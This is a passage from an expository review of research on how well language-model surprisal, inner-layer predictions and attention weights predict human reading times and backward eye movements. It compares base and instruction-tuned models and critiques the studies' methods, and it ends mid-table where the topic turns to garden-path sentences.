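People mostly use instruction-tuned language models, which are pretrained (base) models trained further to follow instructions. This training draws on human preferences, so it could conceivably make a model's expectations more like a reader's. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) tested this in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* with 26 models, using gaze durations from Dundee and self-paced reading times from Natural Stories. The table compares five base models with their tuned versions. Higher scores mean a better fit.

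| Model | Perplexity on Dundee, base → tuned | Fit on Dundee, base → tuned | Fit on Natural Stories, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 76 → 153 | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 75 → 123 | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78 → 112 | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 98 → 132 | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 78 → 93 | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 |

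The tuned version fits better in eight of the ten comparisons, which seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that instruction tuning often makes the fit worse. One reason is that Kuribayashi and colleagues also scored entropy, the model's average surprisal over all possible next words, and the LLaMA-2 models mostly got worse on that measure. The GPT-3.5 models also had lower surprisal scores than the largest GPT-3 model in the study.

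Their main argument is that the tuned models should have improved more at predicting reading times than they did. Tuning raised the perplexity of all five models, meaning they became worse at predicting text, and in these data, base models with higher perplexity predicted reading times better. For example, tuned LLaMA-2 7B has a perplexity of 153 on Dundee and a score of 8.97, while the base model OPT 2.7B has a perplexity of 150 and a score of 9.52. Across models, corpora and measures, 32 of 34 results for tuned models fell below the trend for base models. The smallest GPT-2 and OPT models scored above 15 on both corpora, much higher than any tuned model.

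This supports only the conclusion that instruction tuning doesn't make large models fit reading data as well as small base models do. It provides little evidence about which kind of tuning worsens the fit, because the companies did not release the data they used. The Falcon models were tuned only on example answers, while LLaMA-2 and one of the GPT-3.5 models were also tuned on human ratings, but the models differ in many other ways.

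Kuribayashi and colleagues put instructions in front of the text, such as a request to complete the sentence with the simplest possible grammar. The models generally fit the reading data better with prompts asking for simple language than with prompts asking for complex language, which suggests that the models' predictions are wordier than readers'. Some prompts improved the fit of entropy, but on Dundee none improved the average fit of surprisal compared with no prompt. No combination of prompt and tuned model fit better than the best small base models.

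### The gap to current models

The largest models in these comparisons with a published size are OPT (66 billion parameters) and LLaMA-2 (70 billion). Oh and Schuler left out the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT because they lacked the computing power. Most of the English results come from models released between 2019 and 2023, and the Chinese models stop at 1.4 billion parameters. None of the comparisons includes a current frontier model. Frontier models predict text and solve problems far better than the models tested, and they have gone through much more training after pretraining.

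The decline in fit may level off as models become very large, at least for some texts. In Kuribayashi and colleagues' results for Dundee, the fit of the OPT models dropped from 15.65 at 125 million parameters to 9.52 at 2.7 billion and 9.06 at 13 billion, but rose to 10.30 at 66 billion. On Natural Stories, it fell across the whole range. In the frequency study, Oh and colleagues also found that the very large models differed little from one another in surprisal.

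Closed models are hard to test because calculating surprisal requires the probability of each word the readers saw, and companies often don't provide it. When Kuribayashi and colleagues finished their paper, the GPT-3.5 models they had used were no longer available, and the newer versions did not provide probabilities for the text. Even the older ones had not provided the probability of every possible next word, which is needed to calculate entropy. Anyone with enough hardware can compute these probabilities for models with downloadable weights.

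Researchers could instead ask a closed model which words people will find hard. Kuribayashi and colleagues asked models to rank the words of a sentence by how hard they would be to read. On Dundee, the rankings correlated with reading times at only 0.03 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the same models' surprisal. Current models might do much better than those from 2023. But a good ranking could come from what a model has learned about human readers, so it would not reveal the model's own word probabilities. When the 2023 models ranked words by probability, their rankings correlated only weakly, at most 0.30, with the probabilities they had computed.

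## Reading times and the inner layers of a model

The surprisals discussed so far come from a model's last layer. A transformer is a stack of layers, from six in the smallest models tested here to 80 in the largest, and each layer revises the numbers it receives from the one below. Researchers can also take a prediction from a middle layer. In English, using a middle layer mostly removes large models' disadvantage at the last layer, which has led to the claim that large models are human-like internally.

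### Taking a prediction early

For every token in the text, each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. After the last layer, an output step rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

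The logit lens applies this output step to the vector of an earlier layer and skips the layers in between:

P at layer l = softmax(output matrix × rescaled vector at layer l)

Suppose that only "Presley" and "will" can follow "Elvis", and that a middle layer gives them scores of 1 and 0. The probability of "Presley" is 73%, and its surprisal is 0.45 bits. If the last layer's scores are 5 and 0, the probability is 99.3% and the surprisal is only 0.01 bits. The middle layer's higher surprisal is a better match for readers, who slow down on names.

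*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) calls the series of a word's surprisals from the first layer to the last its layerwise surprisal trajectory.

Training fits the output step only to the last layer, so the step may not give sensible probabilities when applied to earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails for some models, including GPT-Neo, partly because the same feature can take a different form in different layers. The tuned lens therefore adds a translation step for each layer. Researchers train these steps to reproduce the model's final predictions, so the tuned lens, like the logit lens, uses no reading data.

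In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) give an example of how odd the numbers from a middle layer can be. They used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. For one of their twelve texts, they took layer 46 because it had predicted gaze durations best on the other eleven.

| Surprisal | sleep | also | improves | concentration | and |
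|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 46 | 13.01 | 0.02 | 8.87 | 7.95 | 9.51 |
| Last layer | 1.32 | 1.53 | 1.57 | 2.12 | 1.72 |

Layer 46 gives "also" a probability close to 1 and "and" a very low one. No reader would be startled by "and" here, so a layer can fit reading times well on average even when its predictions for particular words differ from a reader's.

### One number or thousands

Researchers can also skip the output step and give the regression model the whole vector. Each vector in mGPT has 2,048 numbers, so the regression must fit 2,048 coefficients instead of one. For the averaged reading times from the English part of MECO, this means roughly one coefficient per word, so the regression can reproduce the data almost perfectly without learning anything about reading.

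Researchers usually guard against overfitting by penalising large coefficients and testing the regression on words it was not fitted to. Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients by penalising their squares, while LASSO sets many of them to zero by penalising their absolute values.

The two methods also test different things. Surprisal from a middle layer tests whether the model's own predictions at that depth follow reading times. A regression on the full vector tests whether reading times can be predicted from any information in the vector, including information the model never uses for its own predictions. For instance, if the vector encodes a word's length, the regression can use it.

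### Large models with human-like layers

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, applied the logit lens to 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and the tuned lens to 14 of them. They compared the resulting surprisals with 15 English datasets, which included gaze durations, self-paced reading times, the N400 brain response, and times from the Maze task, in which people choose each next word from a pair.

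The table shows part of their results with the logit lens, averaged over models. The numbers are gains in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000, and are comparable only within a row. UCL and ZuCo are collections of sentences with both eye-movement and brain recordings, and the fillers are the non-test sentences from an experiment on complex grammar.

| Data | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
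|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 34.8 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 23.1 | 9.8 |
| UCL, gaze duration | 22.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Fillers, gaze duration | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| UCL, total reading time | 211.7 | 175.1 | 119.3 | 32.4 | 3.1 |

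In three of the four gaze-duration datasets, the early layers fit much better than the last ones. Maze times show the opposite pattern, even though they come from the same texts, Natural Stories, as the self-paced reading times.

When Kuribayashi and colleagues scored each model by its best layer instead of its last, larger models no longer did worse on average. Across 34 combinations of dataset and lens, the correlation between a model's size and its best score was significantly above zero. The clearest exception was the Maze data from Natural Stories, where larger models still did worse.

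Taking the best layer favours large models because they have more layers, and the best of 64 will tend to beat the best of six. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore also counted how many inner layers beat the highest last-layer score in the same model family. On Dundee, 73 to 82% of the layers did so in the OPT models with more than a billion parameters, and 80% did in the largest GPT-2. These shares are too high for a lucky layer to be the explanation. Pythia was less consistent, with 73% for its two largest models, about a third for the next two, and zero for the one with a billion parameters.

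The result is also weaker outside English. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested five sizes of the multilingual model XGLM on gaze durations from MECO in 13 languages. The last layer was again rarely the best, but the best layers came later than in the English data. The effect of size changed from negative to positive in only four languages (Finnish, Greek, Russian and Spanish). They suspect that multilingual models partly work through English in their middle layers.

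Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that early layers match fast responses and late layers match slow ones. Readers usually leave a word before the N400 peaks, while the Maze task makes people process each word fully before they move on. By this account, total reading time, which includes rereading, should fit later layers than gaze duration does. In the UCL data, however, total reading time fits the first fifth of layers best, and so does the P600, a brain response that comes after the N400. They accept that they can't confirm the link between speed and depth for these additional measures. The choice of lens can also matter. For the N400 in the UCL data, the first fifth of layers fits best with the logit lens and the last fifth with the tuned lens.

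### Whole vectors in five languages

Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, compared surprisal with the full vectors from all 24 layers of mGPT. They used Provo and the English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish parts of MECO. They tuned the penalties on a few texts and used ten-fold cross-validation on the rest.

The table shows how much each predictor reduced the mean squared error, in squared milliseconds, compared with a baseline of standard predictors. A minus sign means the predictions got worse. The number in brackets is the best layer.

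| Data | First fixation: surprisal | First fixation: vector | Gaze: surprisal | Gaze: vector | Total time: surprisal | Total time: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provo | 2.3 | 17.9 (2) | 40 | 57 (2) | 291 | 198 (2) |
| MECO English | 11.1 | 27.7 (2) | 51 | 140 (5) | 605 | 915 (3) |
| MECO Greek | 3.8 | 4.7 (2) | 276 | 159 (24) | 1,080 | 914 (24) |
| MECO Hebrew | 5.0 | 18.3 (2) | 51 | 21 (1) | 622 | 1,432 (2) |
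| MECO Russian | 18.7 | 21.9 (5) | 89 | 4 (2) | 620 | 438 (24) |
| MECO Turkish | 2.6 | −3.7 (2) | 187 | −14 (24) | 1,643 | 973 (3) |

A vector from an early layer predicts first fixation duration better than surprisal does in every language except Turkish. It predicts gaze duration better only in the two English datasets. Surprisal predicts total reading time better in four of the six datasets, although it is a single number and the vector contains 2,048. Tsipidi and colleagues summarise these results by saying that early layers are better for early measures and surprisal for late ones, but for gaze duration this is true only in English.

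The comparison favored the vectors because the table uses the best of 24 layers, chosen from the same test results, while surprisal was tested only once. Combining surprisal with a vector usually reduced the error further, but the improvement over surprisal alone was never significant.

To check whether the gains were due to chance, Tsipidi and colleagues shuffled the reading times across words in the training data, which left nothing to learn about which words are slow. Most of the gains disappeared or became unreliable. For first fixations in Provo, however, the layer 2 vector still beat a baseline that was also fitted to shuffled times. Its lead was 11.2, compared with 17.9 for the real times. The vector did significantly better with the real times, so it does carry information about reading, but part of its lead may come from the fitting procedure.

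Tsipidi and colleagues' results with the logit lens don't match the English results of Kuribayashi and colleagues. Logit-lens surprisal usually predicted reading times best at layer 23 or 24 of mGPT, and at the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 on Provo. Tsipidi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to size, since both models are fairly small. But mGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, close to the 1.5 billion of the largest GPT-2, and most of the largest GPT-2's inner layers did well on Dundee. Differences between the corpora or model families are at least as likely to be the cause. A problem specific to multilingual models is less likely, because a model trained only on Turkish gave much the same results on Turkish as mGPT.

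### Readers with smaller vocabularies

The best layer may also depend on who is reading. Hayakawa and Saggion used the second-language part of MECO, whose readers speak 21 first languages. They compared readers who scored in the top and bottom quarters (276 and 228 readers) on a vocabulary test, which involves judging whether strings of letters are real English words. They took surprisals from 12 models released in 2024 and 2025, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, which are larger and newer than most models in this literature.

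To summarise where in a model the predictive power lies, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer k by its predictive power, and divided by the number of layers N:

predictive depth = Σ (k × predictive power of layer k) / (N × Σ predictive power of layer k)

If every layer predicted equally well, the result would be just over 0.5. The actual values are between 0.49 and 0.68, so the predictive power is spread widely across the layers.

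For gaze duration, the depth was greater for the readers with small vocabularies in 10 of the 12 models, by 0.024 on average. For total reading time, it was greater for them in only four models, and the average difference was 0.003. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that less proficient readers use context earlier, to make up for slow word recognition, and that deeper layers contain more context. On later visits to a word, all readers have had time to use the context, so the groups look alike.

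The difference between the groups is small. In a model with 32 layers, 0.024 is less than one layer. Two Gemma models account for over 60% of the average. The agreement among ten of the 12 models is also weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because all 12 were tested on the same readers and the same 12 short texts.

The difference between the two measures is more consistent. Total reading time matched deeper layers than gaze duration did in all 12 models for the proficient readers and in 10 of the 12 for the other readers. This fits the idea that slower measures match later layers, but conflicts with the UCL results.

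Hayakawa and Saggion also tested whether a layer that predicts well on some texts does so on new text. They chose the layer using 11 texts and predicted gaze durations on the twelfth. The chosen layer beat the last layer in 21 of 24 cases, which is the best evidence so far that the advantage of inner layers is not an accident of how the layer was selected. The practical benefit was tiny. In the most favourable case, the average error fell from 9.0% with only word length and frequency to 8.7% with the chosen layer, a difference of less than a millisecond for a 250-millisecond gaze.

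### Chance, word length and word pairs

None of these three studies compared its models with untrained ones. Lin and colleagues made that comparison, using full vectors from Pythia models that still had their random starting weights.

| Study | Predictor | Controls in the baseline | How the layer was chosen | Check against chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuribayashi and colleagues | surprisal | length, frequency, previous words | best on the same data | share of layers that win |
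| Tsipidi and colleagues | vector | standard predictors | best on the same test results | shuffled reading times |
| Hayakawa and Saggion | surprisal | length, frequency, previous words | on other texts | prediction of a new text |
| Lin and colleagues | vector | position in the sentence | four fixed depths | untrained models |

In Dundee and Provo, the untrained vectors from larger models predicted first-pass durations better than those from smaller models at all four depths. Training improved the predictions further, but the improvement shrank as models grew, and on Provo it fell to zero. A good fit from a large vector is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned anything about reading.

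Lin and colleagues think that an untrained network works as a reservoir, a set of random connections that happens to preserve patterns in the sequence of words. A simpler explanation may be that even an untrained model gives each token its own random vector, so the regression can learn that "the" is read quickly wherever it occurs. The baseline includes neither word length nor frequency, so the vectors' measured contribution includes the effects of both. Repeating the comparison with those controls would show how much of the untrained models' success remains.

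Surprisal from an inner layer is a single number, so it avoids most of this problem, but it may still reflect simpler properties of words. Early layers predict poorly and will often give every token a high surprisal. If each token gets about 12 bits, a three-token word gets about 36. A word's surprisal is then roughly proportional to its number of tokens, which is highest for long, rare words. In the Dundee corpus, these are the words on which inner layers improved the predictions most. Kuribayashi and colleagues interpret this as correcting large models' overconfidence about rare words, which is plausible. But their baseline, like Hayakawa and Saggion's, assumes linear effects of length and frequency and leaves out the number of tokens.

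Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that surprisal from earlier layers correlated more strongly with surprisal from word-pair counts, while surprisal from later layers correlated more strongly with that of OPT 66B, their most accurate model. They take this as a sign that early layers, like people with limited memory, make moderate use of context. Michaelov and Levy would equally expect this result if reading times follow short-range word statistics. In that case, a large model's human-like layers do little that word-pair counts could not. Adding word-pair surprisal and the number of tokens to the baseline would help separate the two explanations.

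## Matching attention weights to backward eye movements

Surprisal is one number per word, so it can help predict how long readers look at a word but not which earlier word they go back to. Attention weights link pairs of words, and Gao and colleagues use them to predict regressive saccades, the eye movements back to earlier words. Larger models match these movements better than smaller ones do, which is the opposite of the usual result for surprisal in English.

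For every token, each attention head spreads a total weight of one over that token and the earlier ones. *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* (Nastase, 2025) compares this to rereading. A head may give "found" a high weight when the model processes "was", just as a reader who has trouble at "was" may jump back to "found".

### From attention weights to a score

Gao and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using the Reading Brain corpus and the tables of saccade counts described earlier. They gave the models one sentence at a time, which is how the participants had read the text.

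The attention weights connect tokens and the saccade counts connect words, so the tokens have to be merged first. Suppose a model splits "hiker" into "hik" and "er", and "friendly" into "friend" and "ly". One head gives these weights, with the later tokens in the rows:

| | hik | er |
|---|---|---|
| friend | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| ly | 0.04 | 0.02 |

For each part of "friendly", the method adds up the weights to the parts of "hiker", which gives 0.16 for "friend" and 0.06 for "ly". It then averages the two sums, so the weight from "friendly" to "hiker" is 0.11. Gao and colleagues also drop the artificial token that marks the start of the text, since readers never saw it.

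The next step keeps only the part of each table that links a word to earlier words, and strings these cells together into one long column for the whole corpus. Every head in a layer provides one such column, and every reader provides a column of saccade counts, most of them zero. A separate regression for each reader and layer then predicts the counts from all the heads at once:

count(later word → earlier word) = b + w₁ · head 1 + w₂ · head 2 + …

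The regression chooses the weights w, so it can rely on a few useful heads and ignore the rest. Gao and colleagues average the explained variance over readers and take the layer with the highest average. Finally, they divide by a ceiling, which is the variance in one reader's counts that the average of the whole group explains:

score = R² of the best layer / R² of the group average

For native readers, the ceiling is only 15.6% of the variance, because people differ a lot in where they look back. A layer that explains 10% of the variance therefore scores 64% (10 / 15.6).

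### Larger models and tuned models

The 2023 study tested one size of GPT-2, four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, and two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and Vicuna on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) added three sizes of GPT-2 and two other tuned models. It used 51 native readers and 7,388 word pairs.

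The table shows both sets of scores in per cent. The 2025 scores come from the supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*. They are lower partly because the researchers first subtracted some simple patterns from the attention weights, such as attention to the previous word.

| Model | Heads per layer | 2023, native | 2023, non-native | 2025, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
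| GPT-2 124M | 12 | – | – | 17.9 |
| GPT-2 355M | 16 | – | – | 18.6 |
| GPT-2 774M | 20 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 25 | – | – | 17.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 53.0 | 62.4 | 34.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 32 | 52.5 | 61.7 | 35.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 32 | 51.9 | 61.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-Instruct 7B | 16 | – | – | 36.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 32 | – | – | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 36.4 |
| Alpaca 13B | 40 | 55.1 | 63.5 | 37.4 |
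| Vicuna 13B | 40 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 52 | 63.2 | 69.4 | 38.7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 64 | 64.1 | 70.1 | 40.6 |

The score rises with every increase in size within the LLaMA family but doesn't rise among the GPT-2 models. The largest GPT-2 model has 12 times as many parameters as the smallest, while LLaMA 65B has only nine times as many as LLaMA 7B, which counts against the 2025 paper's suggestion that the GPT-2 models may be too close in size for a difference to show. The biggest difference in the table is between the two families, and LLaMA was also trained on over a hundred times as much text as GPT-2. The "scaling law" that both papers describe is therefore a large jump between the two families and a modest rise within one of them. The 2023 paper extrapolates to a score of 89% with native readers at 100 billion parameters, but a straight line through its five scores gives about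 70%.

Instruction tuning makes little difference. In 2023, tuning lowered the scores by up to 1.4 points for native readers, which Gao and colleagues called a small but significant harm. In 2025, Alpaca scored slightly higher than LLaMA at both sizes, but the researchers found no significant difference between tuned and base models. Gemma-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct add little to this comparison because the study did not include their base models.

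When the researchers put "Please translate this sentence into German:" before each sentence, attention within the sentence shifted more in the tuned models than in the base ones. Participants had to answer ten questions after each article, so the researchers also checked whether they began to read more like a model trained for tasks as the session went on. The tuned models' scores did not change over the five parts of the session.

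In the 2023 data, models that predicted the text better also matched readers better. Across the nine models, the score's correlation with prediction loss (higher means worse prediction) was −0.88 for native readers and −0.92 for non-native readers. Much of this correlation comes from GPT-2, which had the highest loss and by far the lowest scores. Without it, the correlations are about −0.58 and −0.70. Across the eleven models with both loss and score in the 2025 supplement, the correlation is only −0.12. The pattern still holds for the base models but not for the tuned ones. For example, Gemma-Instruct predicted the text worst of all and still scored higher than LLaMA 7B.

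### More heads mean more predictors

A layer of LLaMA 65B gives the regression 64 columns, twice as many as a layer of LLaMA 7B. Even useless predictors improve the fit on the data used for fitting, so the larger model could fit better just because it has more columns. This was the most serious technical objection in the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the 2025 paper. Nastase, who signed one of the reviews, wrote a short program to show that the study's ridge penalty did not solve the problem.

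With 7,388 word pairs, random columns explain on average 32/7,387 = 0.43% of the variance for LLaMA 7B and 0.87% for LLaMA 65B. Divided by the ceiling of 15.6%, these become 2.8 and 5.6 points of the score. So about 3 of the 11 points that LLaMA gained between 7B and 65B in 2023 could be due to chance. In 2025 the whole gain was 6 points, so chance could account for nearly half of it if the ceiling was similar. These estimates are rough because word pairs from the same sentence are not independent, which could make the effect of chance larger, and the ridge penalty makes it smaller.

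The number of heads can't explain the gap between GPT-2 and LLaMA. GPT-2's score stayed flat as the number of heads rose from 12 to 25, and Gemma-Instruct beat LLaMA 7B with half as many heads.

In their first reply, the researchers said they had subtracted the scores of untrained models of the same size, with random weights. They gave the same answer to another reviewer, who had pointed out that choosing the best layer also favours models with more layers. Nastase was not satisfied, because chance fits also vary more with more predictors, so the subtraction itself could favour larger models. The researchers then changed their analysis of the participants' brain scans, fitting the regressions on 133 sentences and testing them on the other 15. Larger models still did better.

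The published methods describe no such split for the eye movements, and the penalty is fixed at 1. Nastase later wrote that overfitting does not explain the advantage of larger models, because the study tested them on new sentences. That is a good argument for the brain scans, but for the saccades the paper reports only that the scores of the size-matched control models did not differ significantly. This gives some reassurance, though less than a test on new sentences would.

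### How much distance alone predicts

Many backward eye movements are short, and many attention heads put most of their weight on the previous word. A model's attention could therefore match readers' eye movements fairly well even if the match had nothing to do with the meaning of the sentence.

The 2023 paper contains the numbers for a partial check, although Gao and colleagues used them for a different purpose. They wrote down three fixed patterns that often appear in attention weights: attention to the first word of the sentence, to the previous word, and to the word itself. They then used these patterns, without any language model, to predict the saccade counts. Multiplying the models' scores by the ceilings puts everything on the same scale, the share of variance explained in a single reader's counts:

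| Predictor | Native readers | Non-native readers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the group (the ceiling) | 15.6% | 24.6% |
| LLaMA 65B | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 774M | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Three fixed patterns | 4.7% | 8.9% |

GPT-2's attention weights match backward eye movements hardly better than the fixed patterns do. LLaMA 65B's weights match them about twice as well as the patterns do, so they must capture something more.

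A better baseline would probably predict backward eye movements even more accurately. "Previous word" is a crude measure of distance, and a curve with a separate value for jumps of one, two, three or more words would fit more closely. Readers may also go back to a word because they skipped it, or because the eye landed slightly too far to the right. Word length affects both skipping and landing position. None of the attention studies here includes distance, word length and skipping in a baseline, which surprisal researchers would consider a serious omission. I think this is the most important missing control, and it would be easy to add.

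The 2025 paper subtracts the fixed patterns from the attention weights, partly because it says similar patterns do not occur in human eye movements. But in the 2023 paper, these patterns explain 30% of what the group average explains for native readers and 36% for non-native readers. Subtracting them is still useful, because the remaining score shows what the models add. LLaMA 65B still scores 40.6%, while GPT-2 774M drops to 17.4%, half its 2023 score. Some of the drop may come from other changes to the method.

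At a reviewer's request, the researchers also ran the brain-scan analysis without the subtraction. The smallest GPT-2's score rose from 0.38 to 0.64 and LLaMA 65B's from 0.62 to 0.70, so most of the gap between them disappeared. The eye-movement gap doesn't depend on the subtraction in the same way, since it was already large in 2023, when the researchers left the patterns in.

The 2025 paper also suggests that larger models may be more human-like because their attention relies less on fixed patterns. The LLaMA results are consistent with this, since fixed patterns explain about 50% of the variance in attention at 7B and 45% at 65B. But GPT-2 774M matches readers much less closely than any LLaMA model does, even though fixed patterns explain only 44% of the variance in its attention.

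### Native and non-native readers

Every model in the 2023 study scored higher with non-native readers than with native ones, even though the models had learned mainly from English text. Gao and colleagues point out that the fixed patterns also predict non-native readers better. They conclude that the models perceive language more rigidly than native readers do.

A simpler explanation is that the closer match to non-native readers may result mostly from how the ceiling was calculated. The group average includes the reader whose counts it is used to predict, which raises the ceiling proportionally more for native readers because they agree less with one another. If we assume that any two readers in a group agree equally well, leaving that reader out would lower the ceiling from 15.6% to about 12.4% for native readers and from 24.6% to about 21.9% for non-native readers. LLaMA 65B would then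 score about 80% with both groups, and LLaMA 7B would score 67% with native readers and 70% with non-native readers, instead of 53% and 62%.

### Whether attention is like looking back

One reviewer asked why the researchers used attention weights to measure processing difficulty, when most studies use surprisal or the model's internal vectors. They replied that people don't read words in order. Their first participant read "Could humans live on Mars some day" in the order "humans humans Could humans on Mars on some some day". A model can't sensibly process the words in that order, so they needed a measure that links pairs of words.

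This explains why they used a table of word pairs, but not why attention weights should fill it. A head's weight shows how much it draws on a word, and a model draws on earlier words at every step, whether the sentence is easy or hard. Readers usually manage without looking back, since they remember the last few words. They may look back precisely when memory fails or they have misread something. A high attention weight could then correspond to an easy connection that a reader makes without looking back.

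The same reviewer asked why the study discards forward saccades, which make up most of the eye's movements. The researchers answered that the models attend only to earlier words, and that regressive saccades may be more informative about how readers connect words. That is a fair reason to start with regressive saccades, but in the hiker example the method counts only the jump back to "found". It leaves out the reader's next fixation, on "dog", which may be the word that needed reinterpreting. The researchers also tried using the durations of regressive fixations, but left this analysis out of the final paper because the results were similar and the effects smaller.

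Attention can also be compared with reading times. In *Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) correlated the values of all 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 with five reading-time measures from 18 people. The correlations were weak in the bottom four layers and stronger in the middle and upper ones. Wang, Li and colleagues did not control for word length or frequency, so a head that gives more weight to long or rare words would look human-like.

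The same paper also reports a correlation of +0.33 between GPT-2's word probabilities and gaze duration in normal reading, which would mean that readers spent longer on more predictable words. The correlation was negative for every other model in the study, as low as −0.54. Wang and colleagues interpret the positive correlation as a sign that GPT-2 is more human-like, but it contradicts surprisal theory and most other results for GPT-2. An error in matching the probabilities to the words seems at least as likely an explanation.

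### Models trained on images

In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the saccade method to test whether training on images makes a model process text more like humans do. They compared three text-only models of about 7 billion parameters with vision-language models built from them, giving all the models only text.

Their scoring avoids the main problem in the earlier work. They fitted each regression on four of the five articles and tested it on the fifth, and they chose the layer and the ridge penalty without using the test article.

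Qwen2-VL predicted backward eye movements better than Qwen2 (p = 0.007), and DeepSeek-VL predicted them better than DeepSeek (p = 0.002). The third vision-language model, Idefics2, did not differ significantly from Mistral, the model it came from. In a smaller Qwen2 pair, the vision-language model also predicted better, but the gain in R² was only 0.0015. None of the vision-language models had an overall advantage on the brain scans.

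Wu and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on using attention weights. They took the internal vectors of the two words in each pair, combined them with their difference and their product, and reduced the combination to 128 numbers. Predictions from these numbers showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.0016 for Qwen2 and 0.0033 for DeepSeek. This makes the original result more credible and shows that predictors for word pairs can also be built without attention weights.

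It is less clear that the images caused the gains. Qwen2-VL was trained on a further 1.4 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-VL on about 400 billion, much of it text. Either model might have improved as much from more text alone. Attention also changed in other ways, with the average share on the first word of a sentence falling from 79% to 15% in the DeepSeek pair.

Idefics2's developers adjusted the language model through small add-on matrices instead of retraining all its weights, and its attention stayed closest to the original model's. Wu and colleagues suggest that this explains why it showed no gain. But with internal vectors, its estimated gain was 0.0010 (confidence interval −0.0009 to 0.0029). This interval includes Qwen2's gain, so the data don't show that the two pairs differ. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model for equally long,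 one with images and one without.

### Why size might help here and hurt surprisal

A reviewer of the 2025 paper asked how its results fit with studies in which surprisal from larger models predicts reading times worse. The researchers added those studies to their introduction but did not explain the difference. Both findings can be true because a model can be far too confident that "Presley" follows "Elvis" and still have attention heads that connect words the way readers do.

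The regression has much more freedom with attention than with surprisal. A single coefficient for surprisal can't correct a large model's errors on names, but a regression on attention can select the heads that best predict each reader's eye movements, and a larger model has more heads and layers. Nastase cites brain studies in which larger models kept their advantage after researchers reduced all models to the same number of dimensions. For reading times, however, Lin and colleagues found that larger models' internal vectors predicted worse once they controlled for the number of predictors. None of the saccade studies has compared models of different sizes on new sentences using the same number of predictors.

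The choice of eye-movement measure may also matter. De Varda and Marelli's larger models did better on late reading measures, and regressive saccades belong to the later stages of reading. But Oh and Schuler's larger models did worse on go-past times, which include rereading, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

The difference could also come from the corpus. The Reading Brain sentences are a narrow sample, and the Chinese results show that the effect of model size can vary between texts. Using surprisal from the same LLaMA models to predict reading times for the same sentences would show whether larger models really are worse at predicting reading times but better at matching backward eye movements.

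Finally, much of the apparent effect of size comes from comparing GPT-2 with LLaMA, which differ in more than size and training data. For example, LLaMA's attention uses the distance between two words directly, while GPT-2 gives each position in the text its own vector. If distance explains much of the pattern in regressive saccades, this difference alone could give LLaMA an advantage. The Pythia models differ mainly in size, so they would allow a cleaner test of its effect. Researchers could use the models' surprisal and attention to predict reading times and regressive saccades on new sentences, with distance and word length in the baseline.

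## Sentences built to mislead the reader

Ordinary text is an easy test for surprisal. Most of its sentences are simple, and the constructions on which theories of reading disagree are so rare that a language model could get all of them wrong without losing much predictive power. Researchers therefore also write sentences that are difficult in one particular way and measure how much they slow people down. Surprisal correctly predicts that garden-path sentences will slow readers down, but it far underestimates by how much.

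### One difficulty at a time

Each difficult sentence has a control sentence that lacks the difficulty but is otherwise as similar as possible. For "The hiker found the dog was friendly", the control is "The hiker found that the dog was friendly", where "that" prevents the misreading. Both sentences contain "was", so its length and frequency can't explain why readers spend longer on it in the first. Psychologists call the extra time the garden-path effect.

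Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) put together six kinds of sentence pair for *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. Timkey and colleagues later used the same materials with an eye tracker. Italics mark the words where readers should have trouble.

| Construction | Difficult sentence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative clause | The suspect sent the file *deserves* further investigation | The suspect who was sent the file *deserves* further investigation |
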